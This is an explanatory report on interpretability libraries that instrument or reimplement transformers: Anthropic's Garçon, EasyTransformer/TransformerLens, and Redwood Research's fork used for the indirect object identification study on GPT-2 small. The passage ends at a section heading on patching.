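# Interpretability libraries that rewrite or instrument the model: EasyTransformer, Garçon, rust_circuit, Penzai and the rise of TransformerLens

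## Why researchers rewrite or instrument a model before studying it

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained neural network computes its answers. Developers write the training procedure, but the network learns how to get from input to output during training, and no one has a description of what it learned. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering in three steps: splitting the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis.

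Studying a model's internals requires access to the numbers inside it while it runs, and the code that comes with most models gives little of that access. Several research groups have therefore built their own tools. Anthropic's Garçon adds access points to the company's own model code. Neel Nanda's EasyTransformer, now called TransformerLens, reimplements existing language models and lets the user load the original weights. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, made its own fork of EasyTransformer and built rust_circuit, which represents a model as a graph of operations. Google DeepMind's Penzai represents a model as a data structure that the user edits directly.

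### A forward pass through GPT-2 small

All of these tools handle transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Researchers usually study GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer, a width of 768, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or fragments of words), according to the *GPT-2* page from Hugging Face, whose Transformers library many researchers use to load open models.

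A forward pass is one run of the model from input tokens to output scores. The model looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each of the 12 layers makes two additions to it, one from its attention heads and one from its MLP (multilayer perceptron). Both work from a normalised copy of the stream, rescaled to a standard mean and spread. The model doesn't normalise the stream itself until after the last layer, a detail that *Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* lists among those that readers overlook. The model then multiplies the normalised stream by a 768 by 50,257 matrix to produce the logits, one score per vocabulary entry at each position. A softmax function turns these into probabilities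 for the next token.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head in GPT-2 small has a width of 64 (768 divided by 12) and has query, key and value matrices, each 768 by 64. Multiplying the normalised stream by these matrices gives every position a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. The attention score for a pair of positions is the dot product of one position's query with the other's key, divided by 8 (the square root of 64). The model masks out later positions, and a softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add to 1. For n positions, these weights form an n by n table called the attention pattern. At each position, the head takes a weighted average of the value vectors using that position's row of weights, and a 64 by 768 output matrix converts the result into an addition to the residual stream.

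The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to 768. Researchers call the 3,072 intermediate values neurons, and they call any value the model computes between input and output an activation.

### What an experiment has to do

In *Garcon*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe interpretability work as "poking at" models by examining activations in arbitrary layers, modifying or ablating components, and generally working with more than the inputs and outputs.

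The simplest operation is reading an activation, which means copying it during a forward pass. A researcher might collect one head's attention pattern over a thousand sentences to see which tokens the head links.

Researchers ablate an activation by replacing it with zero, a mean or another uninformative value to see what depends on it. Zero is the easy choice, but later layers may never receive a zero there in normal use, so some of the damage can come from the unusual value rather than the lost information. Using a mean over many inputs reduces that problem. Elhage and colleagues give code that zeroes a single neuron, but note that in practice they might use a mean.

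Activation patching replaces an activation from one input with the same activation from another. Take the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", which have the same number of tokens, so that their positions line up. The researcher runs the Italian prompt and saves, say, the output of one head at the last position, then runs the French prompt with the saved value in place of the head's own. If the logit for "Rome" rises relative to the logit for "Paris", that head's output carries some of what distinguishes the two countries. Unlike ablation, this asks about a particular difference between inputs, and the value that goes in is one the model really produces. (Path patching, a refinement, replaces only what travels along chosen routes between components.)

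The last operation replaces a whole component with a different computation. Johnson (2024), in *Penzai + Treescope*, gives the example of replacing part of a model with a linear approximation, which is easier to analyse. Fine-tuning libraries do something similar when they replace a model's linear layers with versions that have a small trainable add-on.

An attention head is a convenient unit of study, but in all four cases it may not be the right one. Sharkey and colleagues note that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things.

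### Why the original code is awkward

Johnson argues that most model code is designed to make training and inference efficient. It still allows some inspection. Hugging Face's GPT-2, for example, returns the residual stream at each layer boundary if the user sets an option. Researchers use hooks for anything finer.

PyTorch, the framework behind most open models, builds networks out of modules. A module packages weights with a function, `forward()`, that uses them, and it can contain other modules. A hook is a user's function that runs when the forward pass reaches a chosen place. PyTorch's *Modules* (2026) explains that a hook can run just before or just after a module's `forward()`. A hook that runs afterward receives the module, its input and its output. If it returns a new value, the rest of the forward pass uses that value. Users don't have to edit the model's source, so hooks work on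 modules that other people wrote. Hooks therefore seem to provide the first three operations without extra work.

Hooks attach to modules, but much of a transformer's computation happens between them. The PyTorch page contains a toy network with two linear layers and a call to a function, `F.relu`, in the middle. PyTorch lists only the linear layers as parts of the network. A hook can still capture the function's result in this case, because that result is the input to the second layer. Attention scores are harder to capture. In the GPT-2 code on Hugging Face's *modeling gpt2*, the scores are a local variable. One line inside a method multiplies queries by keys, and later lines scale the product. No module starts or ends at that first line, so a hook can't attach there.

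Other values are accessible but stored in an inconvenient form. Each of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 layer has a query, a key and a value matrix. One big multiplication runs faster on a graphics processor than 36 small ones, so the code stores all 36 matrices side by side in a single 768 by 2,304 matrix named `c_attn`. Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2* shows that each forward pass multiplies by this combined matrix, then splits the result into queries, keys and values, and then into heads.

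To study one head, a researcher has to undo the packing:

1. Cut the 768 by 2,304 matrix into three blocks of 768 columns. Columns 0 to 767 produce the queries, 768 to 1,535 the keys, and 1,536 to 2,303 the values.
2. Cut the query block into 12 strips of 64 columns. Head 5, counting from zero, has columns 320 to 383.
3. Stack the strips. The result is a 12 by 768 by 64 array, which is one 768 by 64 query matrix per head.

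Researchers slice the keys, the values and the vector of 2,304 biases the same way. This is not difficult, but an arithmetic mistake produces no error message, so the experiment still runs and the researcher gets results for the wrong head.

On the way out of the attention layer the packing is worse. The code lays the 12 head outputs end to end, 12 times 64 numbers, and multiplies the resulting 768 numbers by one 768 by 768 output matrix. Mathematically the product equals the sum of 12 separate contributions, one for each strip of 64 rows. The code computes only the total, so the amount that a single head adds to the residual stream never exists as a value in memory. For one layer of this code, hooks reach the following:

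| Activation | Shape for n tokens | Can a hook reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the layer | n × 768 | Yes, as the layer's output |
| Queries, keys and values of all heads | n × 2,304 | Yes, but fused |
| Attention scores before softmax | 12 × n × n | No |
| Outputs of all heads, end to end | n × 768 | Yes, as the input of the output matrix |
| One head's addition to the residual stream | n × 768 | No, the code never computes it |
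| MLP neurons | n × 3,072 | Yes, as the input of the MLP's second linear layer |

Speed optimisations have since hidden another value, the attention pattern. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that basic attention writes the full table of attention weights to memory, which becomes a bottleneck on long inputs. At GPT-2's maximum of 1,024 tokens, each head's table has about a million entries, and the 144 heads together have about 151 million, more than the model has parameters. Fast kernels (compiled routines for the graphics processor) such as FlashAttention work through the table in small blocks in on-chip memory and return only the heads' outputs. They can't return the attention pattern because they never build the complete pattern. The problem also affects people outside interpretability. In the forum thread *[Whisper] Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention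 mechanism options*, a user who wanted faster speech recognition with a timestamp for each word found that the timestamps seemed to work only with the slow kind of attention. Even with slow attention, the model returns a copy of the pattern only after the forward pass has ended, too late for anyone to change it.

### Three routes

A group that owns its model code can instrument the model by adding access points to that code. For example, the attention layer of a model that OpenAI published on Hugging Face contains the line `x = hook_save("act_in", x)`, which names the value as the model computes it. Instrumentation avoids the errors that a second implementation could introduce, and the access points work at whatever scale the model runs. But it requires control of the source code, and the result is hard to share. Elhage and colleagues say that their implementation is closely tied to Anthropic's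 model code and infrastructure.

Reimplementation means writing new code for an existing architecture and loading the original trained weights into it. For a small transformer, this code can be short. *GPT-2 in One Function* fits the entire forward pass into about 70 lines of Python. Whoever writes the new code can also decide which parts of the computation to name and which to keep separate. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), a listing of the library's central source file, shows how this gets around the limits of PyTorch hooks. The file defines the model with a small module called a `HookPoint` at every activation of interest. A `HookPoint` returns its input unchanged and exists only to give a hook something to attach to.

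Rewriting a model takes extra work, because somebody has to write the model again and then write a conversion for each family of weights. GPT-2 stores queries, keys and values in one fused matrix, which its loader must split. OLMo 2, a later open model, keeps them in separate matrices, so the loader in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/pretrained/weight_conversions/olmo2.py* (2026) only has to separate the heads. The new code also starts without the original's speed optimisations, and some of these, such as fast attention, conflict with the purpose of the rewrite.

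The remaining approach is wrapping, which leaves the original model code in place and adds access points around its parts. Johnson describes two libraries that do this: pyvene, where the user describes each intervention in a schema, and NNsight, where the user refers to activations by their location in the model. Wrapping can support a new model as soon as its developers release it, and it preserves the original computation because the original code still runs. However, the user must first find the activation, and Johnson complains that every transformer implementation has its own conventions for where things are. A thin wrapper also inherits the original code's fused matrices and local variables, along with any later changes to that code. For example, older versions of Hugging Face's GPT-2 accepted a `head_mask` argument that switched off chosen heads, but the model's forward function in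 version 5.17.0 no longer lists it.

### Checking a rewritten model

A reimplementation is useful only if it computes what the original computes. The standard check is to load the same weights into both, feed both the same n tokens, and compare the logits, which for GPT-2 are two n by 50,257 tables. The logits should agree up to rounding error, but they need not match exactly, because computers store numbers with limited precision and adding them in a different order can change the last digits.

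Mistakes are easy to make. *Building GPT-2 from Scratch*, a tutorial, mentions transposes, normalisations and biases as the likely culprits. The transpose is a real trap with this model. Modular's *Weight adaptation*, from a company that rebuilt GPT-2 in its own framework, notes that GPT-2's stored matrices put the input dimension first, where the new framework's linear layers expect the output dimension first. If a programmer forgets to flip the 768 by 2,304 matrix, the shapes clash and the program stops. The attention output matrix is 768 by 768, so it loads without complaint the wrong way round, and only the logits reveal the error. To find the faulty layer, the programmer can compare the two residual streams layer by layer and look for the first disagreement. (Some libraries also apply weight processing, algebraic changes that keep the model's predictions but alter activations along the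 way, and this comparison works only with it turned off.)

Matching logits are strong evidence that a rewritten model is correct, because a wrong computation with the right weights would be very unlikely to produce the right 50,257 scores at every position. But the match covers only the settings tested. A correction to Hugging Face's GPT-2 code, shown on the code-comparison site SemanticDiff, concerns optional settings that rescale the attention scores, including one that does so according to layer number. The slow attention code applied these settings, but the fast kernels ignored them without warning. The layer-dependent option is off by default, so comparing the two on standard GPT-2 would not have revealed that the fast kernels ignored it.

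## Garçon: Anthropic's internal server for probing large models

Anthropic trains its own language models, so its researchers could add access points to the model code instead of rewriting it. But the largest models were harder to study because they ran on many GPUs (graphics processors). Garçon is a server that keeps a model running on Anthropic's cluster and carries out experiments that researchers send from their notebooks. Elhage and colleagues described it in a December 2021 note, published alongside *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an early Anthropic paper on reverse-engineering small transformers.

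### Why notebooks stop working

Researchers often study small models in a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results and lets the user run one piece of code at a time. The notebook's Python process holds the whole model, so the researcher can register a PyTorch hook, run a forward pass, and read the activation a moment later.

Large models don't fit into that process. The biggest model described in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which Anthropic published in the same month as the Garçon note, has 52 billion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, its weights alone take up 104 GB, while an A100, a standard data-centre GPU of the time, holds at most 80 GB. A machine with eight A100s can hold this model, but a model ten times the size needs several machines. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024)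 gives a figure of 1 TB for 530 billion parameters.

Engineers run such a model as many processes, each holding part of it. A hook registered in a notebook reaches only the modules in the notebook's own process, but the activation the researcher wants may be in another process on another machine. Elhage and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the notebook workflow to this setup, so they left the model where it was and sent the hook to it.

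### From launch to recordings

A researcher starts a Garçon server with one command that specifies the server's name and the path to a snapshot, a saved copy of the model. Garçon automatically detects the model's configuration and the number of GPUs. In the notebook, `garcon.connect("my-garcon")` returns an object that stands in for the remote model, which the team names `rmodel` (r for "remote"). Another function both launches a server and connects to it. It names the server after the model's path, so rerunning the same notebook cell reconnects to the existing server instead of starting a second one. These servers shut down after an hour without use.

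Calling `rmodel.forward` on some tokens runs a forward pass and returns the logits. Researchers access the model's internals through probe points, which are named places where Garçon can read or replace a tensor. For example, `layers.4.mlp.post_activation` is the point just after the MLP's nonlinear function in layer 4. The available points depend on the model's architecture and size.

The researcher attaches a probe function to a point. It takes two arguments: a save context, which is an object for storing things, and the tensor at that point. The simplest example in the note copies an activation:

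```
def save_tensor(save_ctx, tensor):
    save_ctx.tensor = tensor
```

This function returns nothing (`None` in Python), so the forward pass continues with the original value. If a probe function returns a tensor, that tensor replaces the original, as with PyTorch hooks.

The note's code for zeroing a neuron returns a tensor in this way. A function called `ablate_neuron` takes a layer and a neuron and builds the probe function for them. The probe function acts before the nonlinear function, which makes no difference for the usual functions because they turn zero into zero. (The printed code needs a small repair: the neuron's index has one name where the function receives it and another where the function uses it.)

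Garçon sends probe functions to the server using cloudpickle, a Python library that packs up a function's code. Researchers can therefore write a new probe function in a notebook mid-session and run it on the server immediately. Python's standard tool for sending objects between programs, pickle, wouldn't work because it sends only a function's name, and the server doesn't already have the code for a function just typed into a notebook.

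The server runs one process per GPU. Process zero, called rank 0, listens for requests on a network socket. When it receives the packed function and the tokens, it broadcasts them to the other processes, and all of them execute the request in step. They need to stay in step because each GPU holds only part of the model and the processes regularly exchange partial results, so one that skipped a step would leave the others waiting. When the forward pass reaches the probe point, the probe function runs on whichever machine holds that part of the model. At the end, rank 0 gathers the results the user needs and sends them to the notebook.

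The forward pass returns the logits, but saved activations stay on the server until the researcher asks for them. `rmodel.recordings()` returns a dictionary of save contexts, keyed by probe point name. The researcher doesn't need to know which machine held which layer.

Probes also work on backward passes. The user supplies a loss function, and Garçon computes gradients, which measure how much a small change in each value would change the loss. A separate call, `get_parameter`, retrieves the weights, using names in the same style as the probe points.

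### Why researchers must ask in advance

Elhage and colleagues call the interface "somewhat unwieldy". The researcher has to create a probe, run the model and then fetch the result separately. It would be more convenient if the server kept every activation and let the researcher choose among them afterwards. They object to that design mainly because of the amount of data.

The 52-billion-parameter model has 64 layers, each with 32,768 MLP neurons (four times the model's width of 8,192), and accepts texts of up to 8,192 tokens. At 2 bytes per activation, saving the MLP neurons' activations for one text of that length would take 537 MB per layer, or 34 GB for all 64 layers. The attention heads and residual stream would add more. Garçon therefore saves an activation only when a probe function requests it.

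Researchers often don't need the full tensor, even from the one layer they are studying. They may need only a single token position, which takes 66 KB instead of 537 MB, or a summary such as the L2 norm (the length of the vector) at each position, which takes 16 KB. A probe function can contain any Python code, so it can compute the summary on the server, and only the summary has to cross the network.

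The remaining reason is that a save context persists from one forward pass to the next, so in an experiment that runs over many texts, a probe function can update a running result instead of sending something back after each pass.

### The ten strongest activations of every neuron

Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with dataset examples, the pieces of training text that activate a neuron most strongly. Researchers read them to guess what the neuron responds to. Finding them can require running millions of texts through the model.

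With Garçon, the researcher attaches a probe function to the neurons of each MLP layer. The save context for each layer holds ten entries per neuron. After each text, the function finds each neuron's highest activation and, if it exceeds the lowest of that neuron's ten entries, overwrites that entry. The full activation tensor can then be discarded. The entries stay on the machine that runs the layer, and the researcher fetches them once, at the end.

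The note contains no measurements for this example, only the judgement that returning full activations would be "orders of magnitude slower". The following estimate is this report's, not Anthropic's, and assumes the 52-billion-parameter model, a million texts of 8,192 tokens, 2 bytes per activation, 2 bytes per token position, and 12 bytes per entry in the final lists. For each neuron, it counts only the token in each text that activates the neuron most strongly.

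| What the server returns | For each text | For a million texts |
|---|---|---|
| All neuron activations | 34 GB | 34 PB (34 million GB) |
| Each neuron's highest activation and its position | 8.4 MB | 8.4 TB |
| Only the finished top-10 lists | nothing | 0.25 GB |

Transferring 34 PB at 10 GB per second takes about 40 days. The forward passes would take about a day and a half on 64 GPUs, if each sustains 100 trillion operations per second. Returning everything would make the experiment roughly 26 times slower, or 260 times slower at 1 GB per second. "Orders of magnitude" is thus a fair description at 1 GB per second but a slight exaggeration at 10 GB per second.

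Most of the saving comes from reducing the data on the server, and persistent state adds less. Without the persistent lists, a notebook would receive 8.4 MB per text, or about 63 MB per second, which an ordinary network can carry. The lists matter more for short texts. If each text has only 100 tokens, the model processes about 80 times as many texts per second, but the summary of each text stays the same size, so the notebook would have to receive and merge about 5 GB per second.

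Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured the same effect on a different system. They built NDIF, a public server for experiments on open models, and compared it with Petals, which spreads a model over volunteers' computers. Both took about the same time to run a model normally, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching. Petals has to send the activations to the user's computer, where the user changes them and sends them back. NDIF changes them on the server and returns only the final score.

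### Garçon in daily use

Garçon is only about 1,000 lines long, but it relies heavily on software that Anthropic had already written for running models across many GPUs. Elhage and colleagues generally put flexibility ahead of speed. However, an experiment can involve tens of gigabytes of data, so Garçon sends large tensors by a more direct path than it uses for ordinary Python objects.

Many experiments need only a fraction of what probes can do, so the team wrote `easy_garcon`, a wrapper with a simpler interface for looking at the activations from a single text. They compared the probe interface to low-level assembly language and planned to build more convenient layers on top of it as they learned what researchers did most often.

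By December 2021 the interpretability team used Garçon for essentially all of its work, according to the note, and other teams occasionally used it to look inside a model. This is the builders' own report, and it gives no usage figures. The team used Garçon even for models small enough to run in a notebook, partly because it gave every model the same interface. It also shortened what the note calls "time to first plot", a phrase Julia programmers use for the wait between starting work and seeing a first result. Loading even a medium-sized model onto a GPU takes a while, and a server that keeps a popular model loaded removes that wait for everyone who connects.

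The NDIF measurements also support this. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran activation patching on OPT, a family of open models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. When they loaded the models themselves, loading time grew nearly in proportion to model size. On the shared server, the models were already in memory, and each request had a roughly constant communication delay instead. The server was faster for models of 3 billion parameters and up.

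### What the design costs

Elhage and colleagues also acknowledge that probes store state on the server, so an experiment's result can depend on what the researcher ran earlier in the same session. For instance, a top-10 list from yesterday's texts could get mixed with today's if nobody clears it.

Garçon is tied to Anthropic's code, so another laboratory couldn't simply install it. Elhage and colleagues say the details matter less than the way of working, and offer to talk to laboratories that want to build something similar.

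Garçon's users also have to be trusted, because the server runs whatever Python code they send. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that sharing a Garçon server is unsafe and that each user therefore needs a separate copy of the model, which is expensive. The Garçon note contradicts the claim about separate copies, since the server keeps a separate save context for each connection so that several people can use it. But these contexts only keep the recordings apart. A faulty probe function could presumably still crash the server or alter the weights for everyone, which is a tolerable risk among colleagues at one company but not in a service open to strangers.

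NDIF avoids the problem by not accepting Python code. The user's library, NNsight, translates an experiment into a graph of individual operations and sends it as a text file. The server inserts these operations into the forward pass, and users get only a copy of the model's parameters, so they can't damage the original. The rest works much like Garçon. One process receives the request and passes it to all the others, each runs the whole graph on its own slice of the model, and the first process collects the results.

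### What Anthropic has published since

Anthropic described Garçon but did not release it. In the index of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the entry for PySvelte, a visualisation tool from the same month, has a link to code on GitHub, while the entry for Garçon is marked only as a note. (Anthropic did later publish a circuit-tracing library for open models, which it announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*.)

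Job advertisements suggest that Garçon has remained in use. A version of Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* written after October 2023 lists it among the projects a new engineer might work on, and describes it as a way to access a model's internals from a notebook. A later version still lists it, now as a tool for instrumenting models and extracting their activations. Because someone rewrote the description, the mention is less likely to be old text copied from the earlier advertisement. The later version also says that the team runs its own customised inference system, and that the team's daily work depends on changing activations in the middle of a forward pass.

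*The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), the fullest later account of Anthropic's tooling, doesn't mention Garçon by name. By then the team had moved from studying single neurons to studying features, which are combinations of neurons that correspond to a concept. Researchers find features by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on a collection of activations. Capturing only the activations needed for one experiment no longer works, because this training needs activations in bulk and in random order. One collection held 100 billion data points of 1 KB each, or 100 TB. In the team's early shuffling method, every job had to read the entire collection, which eventually took days.

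Anthropic still runs a larger version of the top-10 experiment. To show what each of several million features responds to, it searches 100 million tokens of text for the strongest examples. The activations are already stored, so no model has to run. Each job covers one slice of the text and one group of features, and it lists the strongest tokens for each feature along with a random sample of weaker ones. A second round of jobs merges the lists.

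Access to the weights has become a separate concern. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability*, which a job board reposted, advertises for engineers to work on a new infrastructure effort. One of the projects is a hardened environment in which researchers can experiment directly on the weights of frontier models. The advertisement doesn't connect this to Garçon, but Garçon was also built to run researchers' code next to valuable weights.

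Researchers outside Anthropic had to build their own tools. One was Neel Nanda, the second author of the Garçon note. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) notes that he contributed to that paper while working at Anthropic. After leaving the company, he wrote EasyTransformer, which borrows from Garçon's design but runs on open models.

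## EasyTransformer and Redwood Research's fork of it

Nanda lost access to Garçon when he left Anthropic. When Filan (2023) interviewed him for a podcast, he was doing independent research and was about to join DeepMind's language model interpretability team. In the TransformerLens README, he writes that he was "extremely frustrated" by the open-source tools he found after leaving. There was plenty of good software for training and running models, but very little for examining their internals. He wrote EasyTransformer for people in his position, with a small model, a free online notebook and no company infrastructure.

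Nanda also writes that Garçon's interface heavily inspired EasyTransformer's core features, and he credits Elhage and Chris Olah with building Garçon. EasyTransformer's hook points, which have names like `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern`, work much like Garçon's probe points. But EasyTransformer is a reimplementation, and it runs inside the user's notebook.

### Two repositories with similar names

According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the GitHub repository for Nanda's library dates from 26 August 2022. Redwood Research made a fork, a copy that its new owner can change separately, and used it for *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which came out that November. The paper's code link leads to a repository named Easy-Transformer under Redwood's account, which makes it easy to mistake the library for Redwood's own work. All five authors worked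 at Redwood, one of them also at UC Berkeley. Nanda isn't among them, though they thank him for feedback.

Nanda renamed the main library TransformerLens. The README for version 1.0.0 already has the words "Formerly known as EasyTransformer" under the title. It warns that some changes since the renaming will break older code, and directs anyone who needs the old library to a version tagged `v1`. (So `v1` is EasyTransformer, but 1.0.0 is TransformerLens.)

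### One model for many sets of weights

GPT-style models differ in small ways. Nanda wrote a single transformer with settings for these differences instead of a separate program for each model. TransformerLens calls this transformer `HookedTransformer`. For example, in the source code shown in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/*, a setting determines the type of the final normalisation. To load GPT-2, the library picks GPT-2's settings and converts its weights.

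An experiment written for one model can then run on another after the user changes the model's name. Nanda concedes that the model code is hard to read because it has to handle every variant. He recommends that newcomers start with a separate, minimal GPT-2 that has the same internal structure and activation names.

The loader also unpacks GPT-2's fused attention matrix, so each head has its own query, key, value and output matrices. This makes it possible to study a head from its weights alone. Write x for the normalised vector at the position doing the attending and y for the one it attends to. Leaving out biases and the scaling by 8, their attention score is

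```
(x W_Q) · (y W_K) = x (W_Q W_K^T) y^T
```

and the head copies `y W_V W_O` from the attended position into the residual stream. A head's behaviour therefore depends only on two products, which researchers call the QK matrix and the OV matrix. Both are 768 by 768 in GPT-2 small. The QK matrix determines where the head looks, and the OV matrix determines what it writes.

### Save everything, change one thing

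EasyTransformer's cache lets the user run the model once and choose which activations to inspect afterwards, whereas Garçon required researchers to request each activation before the run. `run_with_cache` returns the logits and a dictionary of activations. In the tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines*, the reader loads GPT-2 small, runs it on a few words and prints the name and shape of every entry in the dictionary, including each layer's attention pattern and residual stream.

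For this call, the library attaches a hook to every hook point. Each hook stores a reference to the activation under the hook point's name, and the library removes the hooks after the forward pass.

Elhage and colleagues had rejected this design for Garçon because of the amount of data, but small models produce far less. GPT-2 small produces about 15 million numbers for a prompt of 100 tokens, or 60 MB at 4 bytes each, counting the residual stream before each layer, the queries, keys and values, the attention scores and patterns, the heads' weighted averages, and the neurons' values before and after the nonlinear function. At the model's maximum of 1,024 tokens, the total is 1.7 GB, most of it attention scores and patterns, which still fits on an ordinary graphics card.

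To change an activation, the user passes a function and the name of a hook point to `run_with_hooks`. This code switches off head 9 in layer 9:

```
def zero_head(z, hook):
    z[:, :, 9] = 0
    return z

logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    tokens,
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.9.attn.hook_z", zero_head)])
```

The tensor `z` contains each head's weighted average of values, with separate dimensions for the text, the token position, the head and the head's 64 numbers. By default, the hook lasts only for this forward pass. An ordinary PyTorch hook stays until someone removes it, so a forgotten one can corrupt the next experiment without an error message.

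### Folding LayerNorm into the next layer

By default, `HookedTransformer` also rewrites the weights as it loads them. The most important change concerns LayerNorm, the normalisation that GPT-2 applies whenever a layer reads from the residual stream. LayerNorm takes a vector x, subtracts the mean of its entries, and divides by their standard deviation. Call the result x'. LayerNorm then multiplies x' entry by entry by a learned scale w and adds a learned bias b. The next step is always a linear layer with a weight matrix W and a bias c:

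```
LN(x)W + c = (w * x' + b)W + c
           = x'(diag(w)W) + (bW + c)
```

Here diag(w) is a matrix with the entries of w on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so diag(w)W is W with each row multiplied by the matching entry of w. The second line describes a linear layer that takes x' as input and has weights diag(w)W and bias bW + c. It gives exactly the same output as the original LayerNorm and linear layer together, and LayerNorm no longer needs a scale or a bias.

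The vector x = (5, 1) is enough to check this. Its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 2, so x' is (1, −1). With w = (2, 3) and b = (1, 0), LayerNorm outputs (3, −3). A linear layer with one output, weights (4, 1) and no bias turns this into 12 − 3 = 9. After folding, the layer has weights (8, 3) and bias 4, and computes 8 − 3 + 4 = 9 from x'.

The library does this for the query, key and value matrices, for the first matrix of each MLP, and for the unembedding, the final matrix that produces the logits. Some models, such as GPT-Neo, have no query, key or value biases, so the library creates biases of zero and adds the term bW to them, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*.

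LayerNorm still subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, according to a comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm_pre.py*. The division can't move into a weight matrix because the standard deviation depends on the input.

Folding makes it easier to measure how much each part of the model contributes to a logit. The final residual stream is a sum of contributions from heads, MLPs and embeddings. To find one head's direct contribution to the logit for "Rome", a researcher can take the head's contribution to the stream, subtract its mean, divide by the standard deviation of the whole stream, and multiply by that token's unembedding column. Without folding, the researcher would also have to apply the learned scale every time.

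### Centring and the remaining steps

Every layer and the final LayerNorm subtract the mean of the residual stream before using it, so adding the same number to all 768 entries of the stream has no effect on anything the model computes from it. The library removes this component by centring the weights and biases that write to the stream. Each vector that the embeddings, attention layers and MLPs write then has mean zero, and so does the stream.

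The matrices that read from the stream have a matching redundancy. Because the entries of x' add up to zero, adding the same number to every weight that feeds one output doesn't change that output. In the two-entry example, the library would subtract the average, 5.5, from the folded weights (8, 3) to get (2.5, −2.5). The output is still 2.5 + 2.5 + 4 = 9.

These arguments don't apply to models with RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean. There, the mean of the stream carries information, so centring would change the predictions. The library can still fold RMSNorm's scale into the next layer.

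Centring the unembedding leaves the output probabilities unchanged because adding a constant to every logit does not affect the softmax. The probability of token i is exp(l_i) divided by the sum of exp(l_j) over the vocabulary, where l_i is the token's logit. Adding k to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by exp(k), which cancels. The library can therefore subtract from each row of the unembedding its mean over the 50,257 tokens, and do the same with the bias, so that the logits at each position have mean zero. TransformerLens' developers recommend this because a component that raises every logit equally would otherwise appear important.

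The remaining default step moves the value biases into the attention layer's output bias. A head averages value vectors using weights that add to 1, so a bias included in every value passes through unchanged, whatever the attention pattern. After the output matrix, it adds the same constant to the residual stream at every position. The library sums these constants over the 12 heads and adds the total to the output bias. It has to do this after folding LayerNorm, because folding produces new value biases.

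Another option, off by default, replaces the pairs of smaller matrices whose products are the QK and OV matrices. Only the products matter, and many pairs have the same product, so the pair found by training is partly arbitrary. The option uses singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, to choose a pair with tidier properties. For example, the new output matrix preserves the length (norm) of the vector it receives, so a head's 64-number vector has the same norm as the 768-number vector it adds to the stream.

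### What the processed model no longer reproduces

All this leaves the predictions intact up to rounding error, but some of the activations differ from those of the original code. For GPT-2 small with the default steps, the algebra above gives:

| Activation | After processing |
|---|---|
| Residual stream | Loses its mean at each position |
| Normalised copy that a layer reads | Lacks the learned scale and bias |
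| Queries, keys, attention scores and patterns | Same |
| Values and their weighted averages | Lack a constant |
| One head's addition to the residual stream | Lacks a constant and its own mean |
| MLP neurons | Same |
| Logits | Shift by one number per position |
| Probabilities | Same |

A classifier trained on residual stream vectors from Hugging Face's code can therefore give different answers on vectors from `HookedTransformer`. To check the reimplementation, users must also either turn off the centring of the unembedding before comparing logits or compare probabilities instead. Each processing step can be turned off separately. TransformerLens' maintainers write in the current README that the wrapper replacing the deprecated `HookedTransformer` keeps the original weights by default, and that users must opt in to get the old numbers.

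The difference can also change the result of an experiment. In the original model, setting a head's weighted average to zero removes both the information it carries from other tokens and the constant from its value bias. In the processed model, the constant remains because it is in the layer's output bias. Zeroing the same head in the two models can therefore produce different effects. Replacing the average with its mean avoids this problem, because the mean includes the constant whenever the average does.

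### Redwood's task

Redwood used its fork to investigate how GPT-2 small continues the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification (IOI). A simple way to solve it is to find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. The team wanted to know whether the model does something like this and, if so, which attention heads are responsible.

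They generated sentences from 15 templates, with 100 first names and short lists of places and objects, all of them single tokens. Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name. GPT-2 small preferred the correct name in 99.3% of the sentences. (Weight processing doesn't affect this measure, because a shift in all the logits cancels when one is subtracted from another.)

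For replacement activations, the team also used sentences without an answer, which had the same templates but three unrelated names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". They knocked out a head by replacing its output with the mean over these sentences, computed separately for each template to keep the grammar the same. A mean over the original IOI sentences would have been worse because it would still contain the information that some name appears twice, though not which one, and the heads under study might depend on that.

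### Patching from a sender to its receivers

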